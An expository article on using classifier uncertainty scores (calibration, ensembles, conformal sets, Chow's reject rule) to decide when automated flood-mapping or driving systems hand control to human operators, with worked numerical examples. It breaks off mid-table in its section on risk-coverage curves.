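# Uncertainty signals as triggers for handing control from automated systems to human operators

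## What a handover on an uncertainty signal involves

Many automated systems run without human input most of the time and pass control to a person when their output is uncertain. A program that reads medical scans can send the doubtful ones to a radiologist, and a car that steers itself can signal its driver to take the wheel. A *handover* is the transfer of a case, or of continuous control, from machine to person, and the rule that starts it is a *trigger*. Usually the trigger is an uncertainty score, the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be wrong, crossing a threshold. This lets the machine do most of the work and directs human attention to where it is needed. But it works only if the score rises when the machine is about to be wrong, and if the person then notices, responds in time and does better than the machine would have.

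A program that maps floods from satellite images may find a patch that could be either flood water or cloud and its shadow. Algorithms often mistake clouds, terrain shadows and smooth surfaces such as runways for water because they look similar in optical and radar imagery, according to *High-Resolution Flood Mapping With Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 via Misalignment-Robust Cross-Sensor Learning* (2026). Clouds are also common during floods, and the same paper cites a study in which Sentinel-2, a European optical satellite, could observe only 28% of flood events. In *SHRUG-FM*, Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025) describe a system that replaces its flood map with a "no prediction" mark in doubtful cases, to show that the user should inspect the image by hand. An analyst can do this at a desk and has hours to do it. *Urban Flood Observations* (2026), a hand-labelled set of flood images,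 gives an idea of what such an inspection involves. Its labellers compared doubtful areas with a version of the image that highlights water, and with sharper aerial photographs of the same place when dry.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for approving systems that keep a car in its lane, at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. When such a system can no longer continue, it must issue a *takeover request*, a signal that tells a person to take control. The regulation calls this a "transition demand". The warning must escalate within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car starts to bring itself to a stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand unless something has failed severely. The car keeps steering itself during those ten seconds, in which it covers about 360 metres at 130 km/h.

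The analyst receives a complete case that won't change during the review. The driver takes over a task already under way and has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing before steering through it. *Lead time*, the time between the alert and the moment by which the person must have acted, is so long for the analyst that it hardly matters, but for the driver it may decide whether the handover works. A flood map can already be wrong when the uncertainty score flags it, and no harm follows as long as somebody checks the map before anyone acts on it. In the car, the score has to rise before the error, early enough to leave the driver some seconds. Because an imminent collision doesn't leave that time, the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself instead of handing over control.

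The regulation's triggers are mostly events and faults (bad weather, missing lane markings, a broken sensor) rather than a single numerical score. This makes less difference than it might seem, because software has to detect the missing lane markings and can fail to do so.

### The chain

Both handovers depend on the same sequence:

1. The system errs, or is about to.
2. Its uncertainty score rises.
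3. The score crosses the threshold and sets off an alert.
4. The person notices the alert.
5. The person acts in time.
6. The person does better than the machine would have done.

The handover fails if any link fails. If the system is heading for an error and each of the five remaining links independently holds 90% of the time, the whole chain holds about 59% of the time. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because what confuses the machine may confuse the person too, as when thick cloud hides the ground from both. *Urban Flood Observations* excluded images whose ambiguities could not be resolved. That is workable when building a dataset, but an emergency service often can't discard such images.

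A handover on an uncertainty signal first requires deciding what counts as an error. A flood map is usually right in some places and wrong in others. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues count a map as a failure if its F1 score is below 0.6. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the map misses water or shows water where there is none. By that standard, the maps for 21% of their flood test images were failures. A stricter service would set a higher threshold and would want different images handed over.

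The regulation includes rules meant to help the driver respond to a takeover request. The car must monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs, such as blinking or head movements, each detected within the last 30 seconds. If it cannot confirm this, it must warn the driver and issue a takeover request after at most 15 seconds of warning. Any film or game on the car's own screen must stop as soon as the car issues the request. These rules make the driver more likely to notice the request, but they do not ensure that the driver then drives well.

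### Confidence, calibration and ranking

A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) is "unsure" only in the sense that it produces a low *confidence* along with its answer. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1, usually the probability the classifier assigns to the category it has chosen. The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the confidence.

One can want two different things from confidence. The first is *calibration*, which is agreement between stated confidence and how often predictions are right. A calibrated classifier correctly labels 80% of the patches to which it assigns 80% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. After predictions are sorted into groups of similar confidence, the ECE is the average gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted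 by group size.

A classifier that is right on 900 of 1,000 patches and assigns 90% confidence to every one has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless as a handover trigger. Any threshold above 90% hands over every patch, and any lower threshold hands over none. If the operator instead picks 100 patches at random, they will contain about 10 of the 100 errors. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that calibration constrains confidence only on average, so a predictor that outputs the same base rate for every input can satisfy it.

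A trigger needs *ranking*, the ability of the uncertainty score to place wrong outputs above right ones. A second classifier might also be right on 900 patches out of 1,000, with a confidence of 99% wherever it is right and 98% wherever it is wrong. It is badly overconfident, since the outputs marked 98% are never right, and its ECE is about 0.09 if all its predictions fall into one group. That is worse than the first classifier's ECE, but only the second classifier is useful as a trigger, because a threshold at 98.5% hands over exactly the 100 errors.

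Letting a classifier decline to answer in this way is called *selective prediction*, and the share of cases it keeps is its *coverage*. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above its errors. If the ideal classifier is 90% accurate overall, it can keep 90% of cases with no errors. The paper also examines rescaling confidence values after training, a popular remedy for overconfidence. Most rescaling methods don't change the order of the values, so a system that hands over the least confident tenth of cases would still send the analyst the same ones.

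Calibration still matters when choosing a threshold. A rule such as "hand over anything below 95%" has a clear meaning only if the system is right about 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. If the score is used only to rank cases, calibration can be skipped, as Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues deliberately do.

Overall accuracy cannot replace either property. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, point out that a test accuracy of 99% does not help a supervisor decide whether the current case is the one in a hundred that the system gets wrong. It also does not show whether that case resembles the test cases.

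*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was built on and the data it meets in use. The inputs may look different while the task stays the same (the same fields, seen through haze), new categories may appear, or the relation between input and right answer may change. Lehmann and colleagues call haze over familiar scenes a near shift and a distinctly different sensor or region a far one. A score that is well calibrated and ranks cases well on familiar data may not do so on shifted data. Unfamiliar cases are a large part of why people want handovers, and the score has been tested least on them.

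*Uncertainty-Aware Wildfire Smoke Density Classification from Satellite Imagery via CBAM-Augmented EfficientNet* (Chodavarapu, 2026) describes a classifier that grades smoke as light, moderate or heavy and is meant to send uncertain patches to an analyst. It was right 91% of the time on ordinary test images. When cloud was added to the images, the classifier mistook it for heavy smoke and accuracy fell to about 44%. The average uncertainty score also fell, from 0.074 to 0.032 under mild cloud and 0.043 under strong cloud. The labels in this test came from a formula applied to the colours of the same images, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the classifier grades real smoke. The fall in uncertainty matters more for handover, because the classifier would probably have sent the analyst fewer patches when more than half its answers were wrong.

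### Alerts and the people who receive them

A *false alarm* is an alert raised when the system would have been right, and a *miss* is an error that raises no alert. As a system becomes more accurate, false alarms tend to make up a larger share of its alerts. Suppose a system errs in 20 cases out of 1,000, and its trigger catches 16 of those errors but also flags a tenth of the 980 correct outputs. The operator gets 114 alerts, of which 98, or about six in seven, are false.

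People respond to such a system in two ways, and can do either well or badly. *Compliance* is acting when an alert sounds, and *reliance* is leaving the system alone when none does. A driver who takes the wheel at every takeover request complies, and one who reads a book between requests relies. The distinction matters because the two protect against different failures. Even perfect compliance can't catch a miss, where the system should have sounded an alert but didn't. Only someone who doesn't rely entirely on the absence of alerts can catch a miss, by taking over without a request.

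Trust underlies both, and the standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treat reliance as behaviour, and use the word for any use of automation, not only for leaving it alone when no alert sounds. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust a system and still not use it because switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

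*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, which leads to misuse. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Trust that falls short of capability is distrust, which leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. More trust is therefore not always better, but Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, complain that some researchers still try to maximize it.

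People can have the same problem as the constant 90% classifier. A driver who always trusts a 90% reliable car to the same degree is well calibrated on average, but that trust doesn't help them judge when to take over. Lee and See have two further terms for what it lacks: *resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. An uncertainty signal can be seen as an attempt to supply temporal specificity from outside, by alerting the person when the system is less reliable.

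People who learn about an automated system only by using it learn mostly from the times it works well. Walker and colleagues describe a road study in which 15 first-time users of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, with no substantial drop. They had read about the system's limits in the manual beforehand, but drivers tend to forget limits they don't encounter on the road. A takeover request may then involve a situation the driver has stopped expecting.

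### Which evidence bears on which link

No single kind of study tests the whole handover chain well. Theoretical analysis can show where to set the threshold, but only under assumptions about how well the uncertainty score ranks cases and how well the operator performs.

Tests on stored data are the best source on whether the uncertainty score rises with error and crosses the handover threshold, because the right answers are known and researchers can count every miss. These tests began with satellite images and moved on to medicine, robotics and text. They usually involve no human operator, so researchers either drop the handed-over cases from the calculation or count them as solved.

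Experiments with people test whether they notice the alert, act in time and sometimes whether they perform better. These experiments commonly leave out the machine's side, because the experimenter decides when the alert sounds. Speed is also easier to measure than skill. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of how quickly drivers take over. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on that study, later listed the limits of that work in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020). It measured the time taken to take over but not the quality of the takeover, the drivers knew they were in an experiment, and the averages conceal individuals who took much longer. They note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

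In field use, the entire handover chain runs with real workloads and real stakes, but often nobody checks the cases the machine kept, so misses go uncounted. Accident reports have the opposite bias, because a handover that went well seldom leads to an investigation. They can trace a failed handover step by step, sometimes to the second, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate.

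## How a classifier measures its own uncertainty

Most uncertainty scores start from the numbers a neural network computes just before its answer. For each input, the network produces one raw score per class, called a *logit*, which can be any positive or negative number. The *softmax* function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

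Suppose a flood-mapping network gives a patch a logit of 4 for water, 2 for cloud shadow and 0 for dry land. The exponentials of these logits are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. The network labels the patch as water, and its *softmax confidence* is the largest of the three probabilities, 86.7%. Because the exponential function grows fast, raising the logit for water from 4 to 6 increases the confidence to 98%.

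Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, showed that this number can be both misleading and useful. When they fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, compared with 86% on real digits that it misread. Yet its right answers tended to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. They measured this with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 97% for the digits and 87% for a harder task with 100 kinds of image.

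Confidence was much worse at detecting inputs that differed only slightly from the training data. A program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text, had an average confidence of 93% on weblogs. Using its confidence to tell weblogs from newspaper text gave an AUROC of only 61%.

Softmax confidence ignores how the remaining probability is spread. *Entropy* takes every class into account:

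$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, at 1 bit for two classes and 1.58 bits for three. The patch above has 0.64 bits. Probabilities of 50/50/0 and 50/25/25 give the same confidence, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits. With only two classes, entropy and confidence always rank cases identically, since both depend only on the distance from 50/50. The difference is often small even with more classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score closely related to entropy, and its results were similar to those of plain confidence.

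### Computing the expected calibration error

For $n$ predictions sorted by confidence into $M$ groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a group, acc the share that are right and conf their average confidence. Here is the calculation for 1,000 patches in three groups:

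| Average confidence | Patches | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of patches × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 95% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.030 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.070. This classifier is underconfident in the lowest group and overconfident in the other two. The ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so these errors don't cancel. Comparing average confidence (87%) with overall accuracy (82%) would give only 0.05.

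Inside a group, however, errors still cancel. If the middle group had an accuracy of 80%, its gap would be zero. Yet half of its 300 patches might show open fields, where the classifier is always right, and the other half steep terrain, where it is right 60% of the time. An analyst who applied the 80% to every patch would waste effort on the fields and trust the steep patches too much.

The result also depends on where the groups begin and end, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*. For the classifier that is 99% confident in its 900 right answers and 98% confident in its 100 errors, splitting the single group into two, one for each confidence level, raises the ECE from 0.089 to 0.107.

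Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated only from the predictions a program makes. A program that outlines flooded houses and gives each outline a confidence score assigns no score to a house it misses, so it could miss half of the flooded houses and still have an ECE of zero.

The *Brier score* is calculated for each case separately, without grouping. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for the right class, 0 for the others), averaged over the classes. In a two-class problem, 80% confidence gives a penalty of 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Successes on fields therefore don't cancel out mistakes on mountain patches, though a single average over all patches still won't show where the mistakes are.

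### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the accurate, very deep networks of the time were badly overconfident, while an older and smaller design was much less so. One 110-layer network, on images of 100 kinds, had an ECE of 16.5%. Dividing every logit by the same number cut this to 1.3%. The method is *temperature scaling*, and the number is the temperature $T$:

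$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

Dividing the logits 4, 2 and 0 by a temperature of 2 gives 2, 1 and 0. The label remains "water", but the probability of water falls from 86.7% to 66.5%, while shadow rises from 11.7% to 24.5% and dry land from 1.6% to 9.0%. The entropy rises from 0.64 to 1.20 bits.

To choose $T$, engineers set aside labelled examples that the network did not see in training. They then pick the temperature at which the probabilities of the true labels, $p_{y_i}(T)$, fit best, by minimising

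$$-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(T)$$

The search takes a fraction of a second. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that there is a single best temperature as long as the network gets at least one of these examples wrong. If it gets them all right, which can easily happen with a small set, the best temperature is zero and every confidence goes to 100%. They also prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes a predicted class. They trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether predicted probabilities vary too much or too little, though Guo and colleagues knew of no use for calibration before their own. Gillis and Trappenberg add that, before any rescaling, newer network designs are often better calibrated than those of 2017.

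As a handover trigger, a rescaled confidence is often no better than the original. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap $d$ between the larger and the smaller logit:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A larger gap means higher confidence at any temperature, so the patches keep their order. An older method, Platt scaling, multiplies the logit by one fitted number and adds a second. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that for two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the added number. Adding a number moves the point at which the classifier switches between classes, so it can change which cases lie closest to that point.

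With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose one patch has probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, and another has 55%, 44% and 1%. At a temperature of 2, their confidences fall to 46% and 49%, so the first patch now ranks below the second. This reordering is a side effect, since the temperature is not fitted to improve the ranking.

Temperature scaling also can't correct for a shift that is absent from the held-out examples. Guo and colleagues assume that training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose a network has 95% confidence on clear images but is right on 90% of them, and a fitted temperature lowers its confidence to 90%. If haze then reduces accuracy to 60% but barely changes the logits, the same temperature still gives a confidence of about 90%. In tests on satellite images, Lehmann and colleagues found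 that neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could offset the damage done by shift.

### Ensembles and dropout

A different approach is to train several networks and check whether they agree. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) suggest five networks as a default. Each network trains on all the data, but starts from different random weights and processes the examples in a different random order. For a new input, the ensemble averages the five networks' predicted probabilities. Training each network on its own random resample of the data, a common practice with other kinds of model, made the results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks do better with more data.

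*Monte Carlo dropout* needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units at each training step, and engineers normally disable it after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, gave a theoretical justification for using it to measure uncertainty. The engineer leaves dropout on, runs the same image through the network several times, and treats the outputs as if they came from the members of an ensemble.

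Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles have generally beaten dropout in benchmarks, particularly under distribution shift. The usual explanation is that networks with different random starts reach substantially different solutions, while dropout produces variations on a single one. Those variations agree too often, especially on inputs far from the training data. An ensemble of five networks takes five times the computing of one. Designs that reduce this by sharing most weights between members can lose the benefit. Later researchers found that the members of one such design, BatchEnsemble, were nearly identical, so their agreement is little evidence that an answer is right. The advantage of full ensembles also shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated.

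### Noise in the data and disagreement between members

An ensemble makes it possible to split entropy into two parts. If member $i$ of $N$ gives the probabilities $p_i$, and $\bar{p}$ is their average, then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total entropy}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} H(p_i)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Average member entropy stands for noise in the data, which researchers call *aleatoric* uncertainty. *Mutual information* measures disagreement between the members and stands for gaps in what the model has learned, or *epistemic* uncertainty. In practice, one computes the total entropy and the average member entropy, and the difference is the mutual information. Two members and two classes, water and shadow, are enough to show how this works:

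| Member 1 (water/shadow) | Member 2 (water/shadow) | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 1 bit | 0.971 bits | 0.029 bits |
| 100/0 | 90/10 | 0.286 bits | 0.234 bits | 0.052 bits |

When both members give 50/50, they have learned that patches like this one are water about half the time, and more training images of the same kind would not change their predictions. When one member gives 100/0 and the other gives 0/100, the training data evidently did not determine the answer, and the two networks generalised differently. Training on labelled examples of such patches would make their predictions agree. The average is 50/50 either way, so neither total entropy nor the ensemble's confidence distinguishes the two cases.

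Whether the ensemble's members disagree or are each unsure may not matter for deciding whether to hand over, since the ensemble is about equally likely to be wrong in either case, but it does affect what the analyst can do. If the members are at 100/0 and 0/100, the analyst's own label is worth adding to the training data. If both are at 50/50, an analyst looking at the same image may do no better than the network and may need another source, such as a radar image that shows the ground through cloud. Adding radar to the network's inputs could also resolve the "noise". Gillis and Trappenberg therefore treat the split between the two kinds of uncertainty as a modelling convention that depends on the chosen model and inputs, not as a property of the data.

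The 60/40 pair shows a weakness of mutual information, which is close to zero because neither member is confident, even though they favour different answers. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists a related objection, that mutual information isn't highest under complete ignorance. One way to picture complete ignorance is an ensemble whose members are spread evenly over every probability of water from 0 to 1. Its mutual information would be only about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for the pair with opposite certainties. The same paper cites work in which existing estimates of epistemic uncertainty performed barely better than chance once the data were appreciably noisy.

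When a small ensemble is confident, its measured uncertainty also has to contain more noise than disagreement, whatever the real cause, as *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically. In the table's last row, for example, two members average 95/5. The furthest apart they can be is 100/0 and 90/10, so mutual information can't exceed 0.052 bits, or 18% of the total. Larger networks tend to be more confident. In experiments with image classifiers of about 4 to 41 million parameters, mutual information's share of the total fell as the networks grew, to roughly 20% for the largest, and rose again when members were added. A mutual information threshold tuned for one ensemble may therefore trigger far fewer handovers after an upgrade to larger networks.

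In the same experiments, average member entropy was often better than mutual information at identifying images from classes left out of training, even though mutual information is the score meant to detect them. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) still uses mutual information because it has worked in practice for finding misclassified and unfamiliar inputs, but notes that the two kinds of uncertainty often do not separate cleanly. Total entropy can be just as high for a familiar but noisy image as for an unfamiliar one. The theory does not establish which score is the better trigger for a given system.

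### Distance from the training data

All of these scores depend on probabilities over a fixed list of classes, so they work less well when the input belongs to none of them. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, give the example of a driving system that was trained on urban streets and then encounters a kangaroo. They call this a *semantic* distribution shift, as opposed to a *covariate* shift, in which only the appearance of the input changes. Softmax must still divide 100% of the probability among the known classes, and several networks may agree on the same wrong class.

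Distance scores measure how far an input lies from the training data. The distance between raw pixels is not very informative, so the calculation normally uses an *embedding*, the list of numbers by which one of the network's inner layers represents an image. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues sort the embeddings of the training images into 64 clusters, which saves storing all of them. They then find the cluster centre $\mu_c$ nearest to the new image's embedding $e(x)$ and compute

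$$u(x) = \frac{\lVert e(x) - \mu_c \rVert}{\bar{d}_c}$$

where $\bar{d}_c$ is the average distance of that cluster's own training images from its centre. A score of 3 means that the new image is three times as far out as a typical member of the cluster. Another common choice, the *Mahalanobis distance*, also takes into account that training images may be widely scattered in one direction and tightly packed in another.

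Such a score depends on the quality of the embedding. A network learns to keep the differences that help with its task and may discard others, so a strange image can end up close to ordinary ones. Some methods constrain training to keep distant inputs distant in the embedding. Gillis and Trappenberg rate the best of these methods close to ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with about as much computation as a single network, but caution that their reliability depends on design and training choices. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues add a check that compares a location's elevation, land cover and other features with those in the training data, without using the network.

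Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide to error. A network may correctly map an obvious lake in a region it has never seen and fail on a shadowed valley that resembles hundreds of its training images. Systems therefore usually combine distance with entropy or confidence.

### Conformal prediction sets

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, such as "water or cloud shadow", and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a book in 2005. The method works on top of any classifier. Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024), in *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, apply a popular version to satellite images. Leaving out a random step that trims the sets, it runs as follows for an error rate of 10%:

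1. Set aside labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, say 999 of them.
2. For each one, add up the classifier's probabilities from the most likely class downwards until the true class is included. The total is that example's score.
3. Put the scores in ascending order and take the 900th as the threshold. In general, with $n$ examples and an error rate $\varepsilon$, it is the score at position $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up.
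4. For a new input, add classes in order of probability until their total reaches the threshold. Those classes form the prediction set.

If the threshold is 95%, the patch with probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% gets the set "water or cloud shadow", because water alone is below the threshold. Any set with more than one class is a natural trigger for handing the case to a human operator.

For a new input $X$ with true class $Y$ and prediction set $C(X)$, the guarantee is

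$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

on the condition that the set-aside examples and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. The reasoning is short. Together with the new case there are 1,000 scores, and under exchangeability the new one is equally likely to hold any position among them. It is therefore among the lowest 900 with a probability of at least 90%, and whenever it is, the set contains the true class. The argument doesn't require the classifier to be calibrated, or even any good.

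The 90% is an average over all inputs and over possible draws of the set-aside examples, and it does not apply to each case or each kind of case. If 900 of 1,000 patches show farmland and 100 show mountains, the prediction sets could contain the correct label for every farmland patch and no mountain patch, and coverage would still be 90%.

The guarantee also does not carry over to the cases the machine keeps. Suppose the classifier gives 500 patches a prediction set containing every class and another 500 a set containing a single class. The full sets are always right. If 400 of the single-class sets are right, coverage is 900 out of 1,000, exactly the 90% guaranteed. But a system that hands the patches with full sets to an operator and keeps the rest is wrong on one in five of the patches it keeps.

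The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the sets. A useless classifier can satisfy it by listing nearly every class for nearly every input, and almost all inputs then go to the analyst.

Under distribution shift, exchangeability fails and the guarantee no longer holds. Whether the sets still grow enough to alert someone can depend on the network. When Bhattacharjee and Jung added noise to satellite images with ten land-cover classes, one network's average set grew from 1.2 classes to more than 7, while that of a more overconfident network stayed at about one. The sets are computed from the same softmax probabilities as the confidence, so overconfidence makes them too small. Bhattacharjee and Jung therefore recommend choosing a network whose entropy rises with noise if set size is to serve as a warning.

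## The theory of when to pass a case to a person

The uncertainty score at which a system should pass a case to a person depends on how much harm an error does, how often the person errs and what the person's time is worth. Most later theory builds on a rule that the engineer C. K. Chow developed in two papers, from 1957 and 1970, both reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The first concerned machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. A smudged character can resemble two digits, so Chow let the machine reject it. The 1970 paper mentions a second scan or "manual inspection" as ways to handle rejects.

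Chow put a cost on each outcome: $W_e$ for an error, $W_r$ for a reject and $W_c$ for a correct reading. The average cost is lowest if the machine rejects a case whenever the probability of its best answer is below $1 - t$, where

$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

Here a reject has one fixed cost, whatever happens to it afterwards. If it goes to a person who can also be wrong, that cost has two parts. Let an error cost $C$, the person's attention cost $r$, and the person err with probability $h$. If the machine is right with probability $p$, keeping the case costs $(1-p)C$ on average and handing it over costs $r + hC$. Handover is the better choice when

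$$(1-p)\,C > r + hC, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - h - \frac{r}{C}$$

Chow's formula gives the same threshold if one sets $W_e = C$, $W_r = r + hC$ and $W_c = 0$.

Suppose a wrong label on a flood map counts as a loss of 100, an analyst's attention counts as a loss of 2, and the analyst is wrong 10% of the time. Passing a case to the analyst then has an expected loss of 12, and the threshold is 1 − 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.88. If the machine has an 88% chance of being right, its expected loss is also 12. At 80% its expected loss is 20, so the analyst should take the case. At 95% it is 5, so the machine should keep it.

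*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule in which each case has its own cost of rejection. The person's error rate, $h$, can also vary by case. On a patch under thick cloud, the machine and the analyst might each be wrong 45% of the time, because both see the same cloud. The expected loss is then 45 if the machine keeps the case and 47 if it hands the case over, so the handover wastes the analyst's time even though the machine is close to guessing.

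If $h + r/C$ is above 0.5, a two-class system should never hand over a case, because the more likely of its two answers always has a probability of at least 50%. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) lists a similar condition, that rejecting a case must cost less than guessing at random.

Some errors may also be more serious than others. Chow remarked in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk might be less serious than reading it as a nine. Suppose missing flood water costs 100 and marking dry land as water costs 20, with the analyst as before. If the probability of water is $q$, the expected cost is $100q$ for calling the patch dry, $20(1-q)$ for calling it water, and $4 + 8q$ for handing it over. Handing it over has the lowest expected cost when $q$ is between about 4% and 57%. The system should therefore hand over a patch that is 95% likely to be dry, but should itself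 label a patch as water if it is 60% likely to be water.

### When the stated probability is wrong

The rule uses the true probability that the classifier is right, but the classifier supplies only an estimate. Suppose the estimate for a patch is 95% and the true probability is 70%. Because the estimate is above the 88% threshold, the machine keeps the patch at an expected cost of 30, whereas sending it to the analyst would have cost 12.

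The opposite mistake, underconfidence, does less harm. If the classifier states 80% but is right 95% of the time, handing over the case gives an expected loss of 12, compared with 5 if the machine had kept it. With these figures, a needless handover adds at most 12 to the expected loss, while wrongly keeping a case can add up to 88.

Some miscalibrated scores do no harm. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. With a threshold of 88%, stating 99% for a patch whose true probability is 90% doesn't change the decision, because both values are above the threshold. If the distortion is the same everywhere and preserves the ranking, moving the threshold to the stated confidence that corresponds to a true 88% is enough to correct the decisions.

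A single threshold can fail when the distortion differs between kinds of case. Suppose patches labelled "water" at 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, and patches labelled "dry" at 85% are right 95% of the time. Any single threshold that hands over the first group also hands over the second. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejects when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Setting these thresholds requires enough labelled examples of every class.

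Wrong probabilities can also hide their own effects. In 1970 Chow proved that, if the probabilities are exact, the error rate follows from the reject rates alone:

$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s \, dR(s)$$

Here $R(s)$ is the share of cases rejected when the threshold is $1-s$, and $E(t)$ is the share of all cases that the machine keeps and gets wrong. The formula adds up the machine's own probability of error for every case it keeps, so nobody has to check the answers. But in a 1972 paper reprinted in the same volume, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell found that the method underestimates the true error when engineers estimate the model's parameters from data, as they nearly always do.

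A recent calculation by Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, has the same weakness. They calculated that a system for deciding whether two database records match could reach an F1 score above 0.985 while sending fewer than 3% of pairs to reviewers. They did not know the correct answers for these pairs and treated the system's scores as exact probabilities, an assumption they state. They attribute the good result to the system's extreme confidence on most pairs, but an overconfident system would have produced an equally good figure.

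### Risk and coverage

To compare triggers without fixing the costs, researchers look at every possible threshold at once. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the machine keeps case $x$ and 0 when it hands it over, and $\ell(x)$ is 1 when its answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[g(x)\,\ell(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

*Selective risk* is simply the error rate among the cases the machine keeps. Plotting it against coverage gives the *risk-coverage curve*. Here is the calculation for five patches, starting with the one that has the highest confidence:

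| Patch added | Coverage | Errors kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| Right | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| Wrong | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| Right | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| Wrong | 100% | 2 | 40% |

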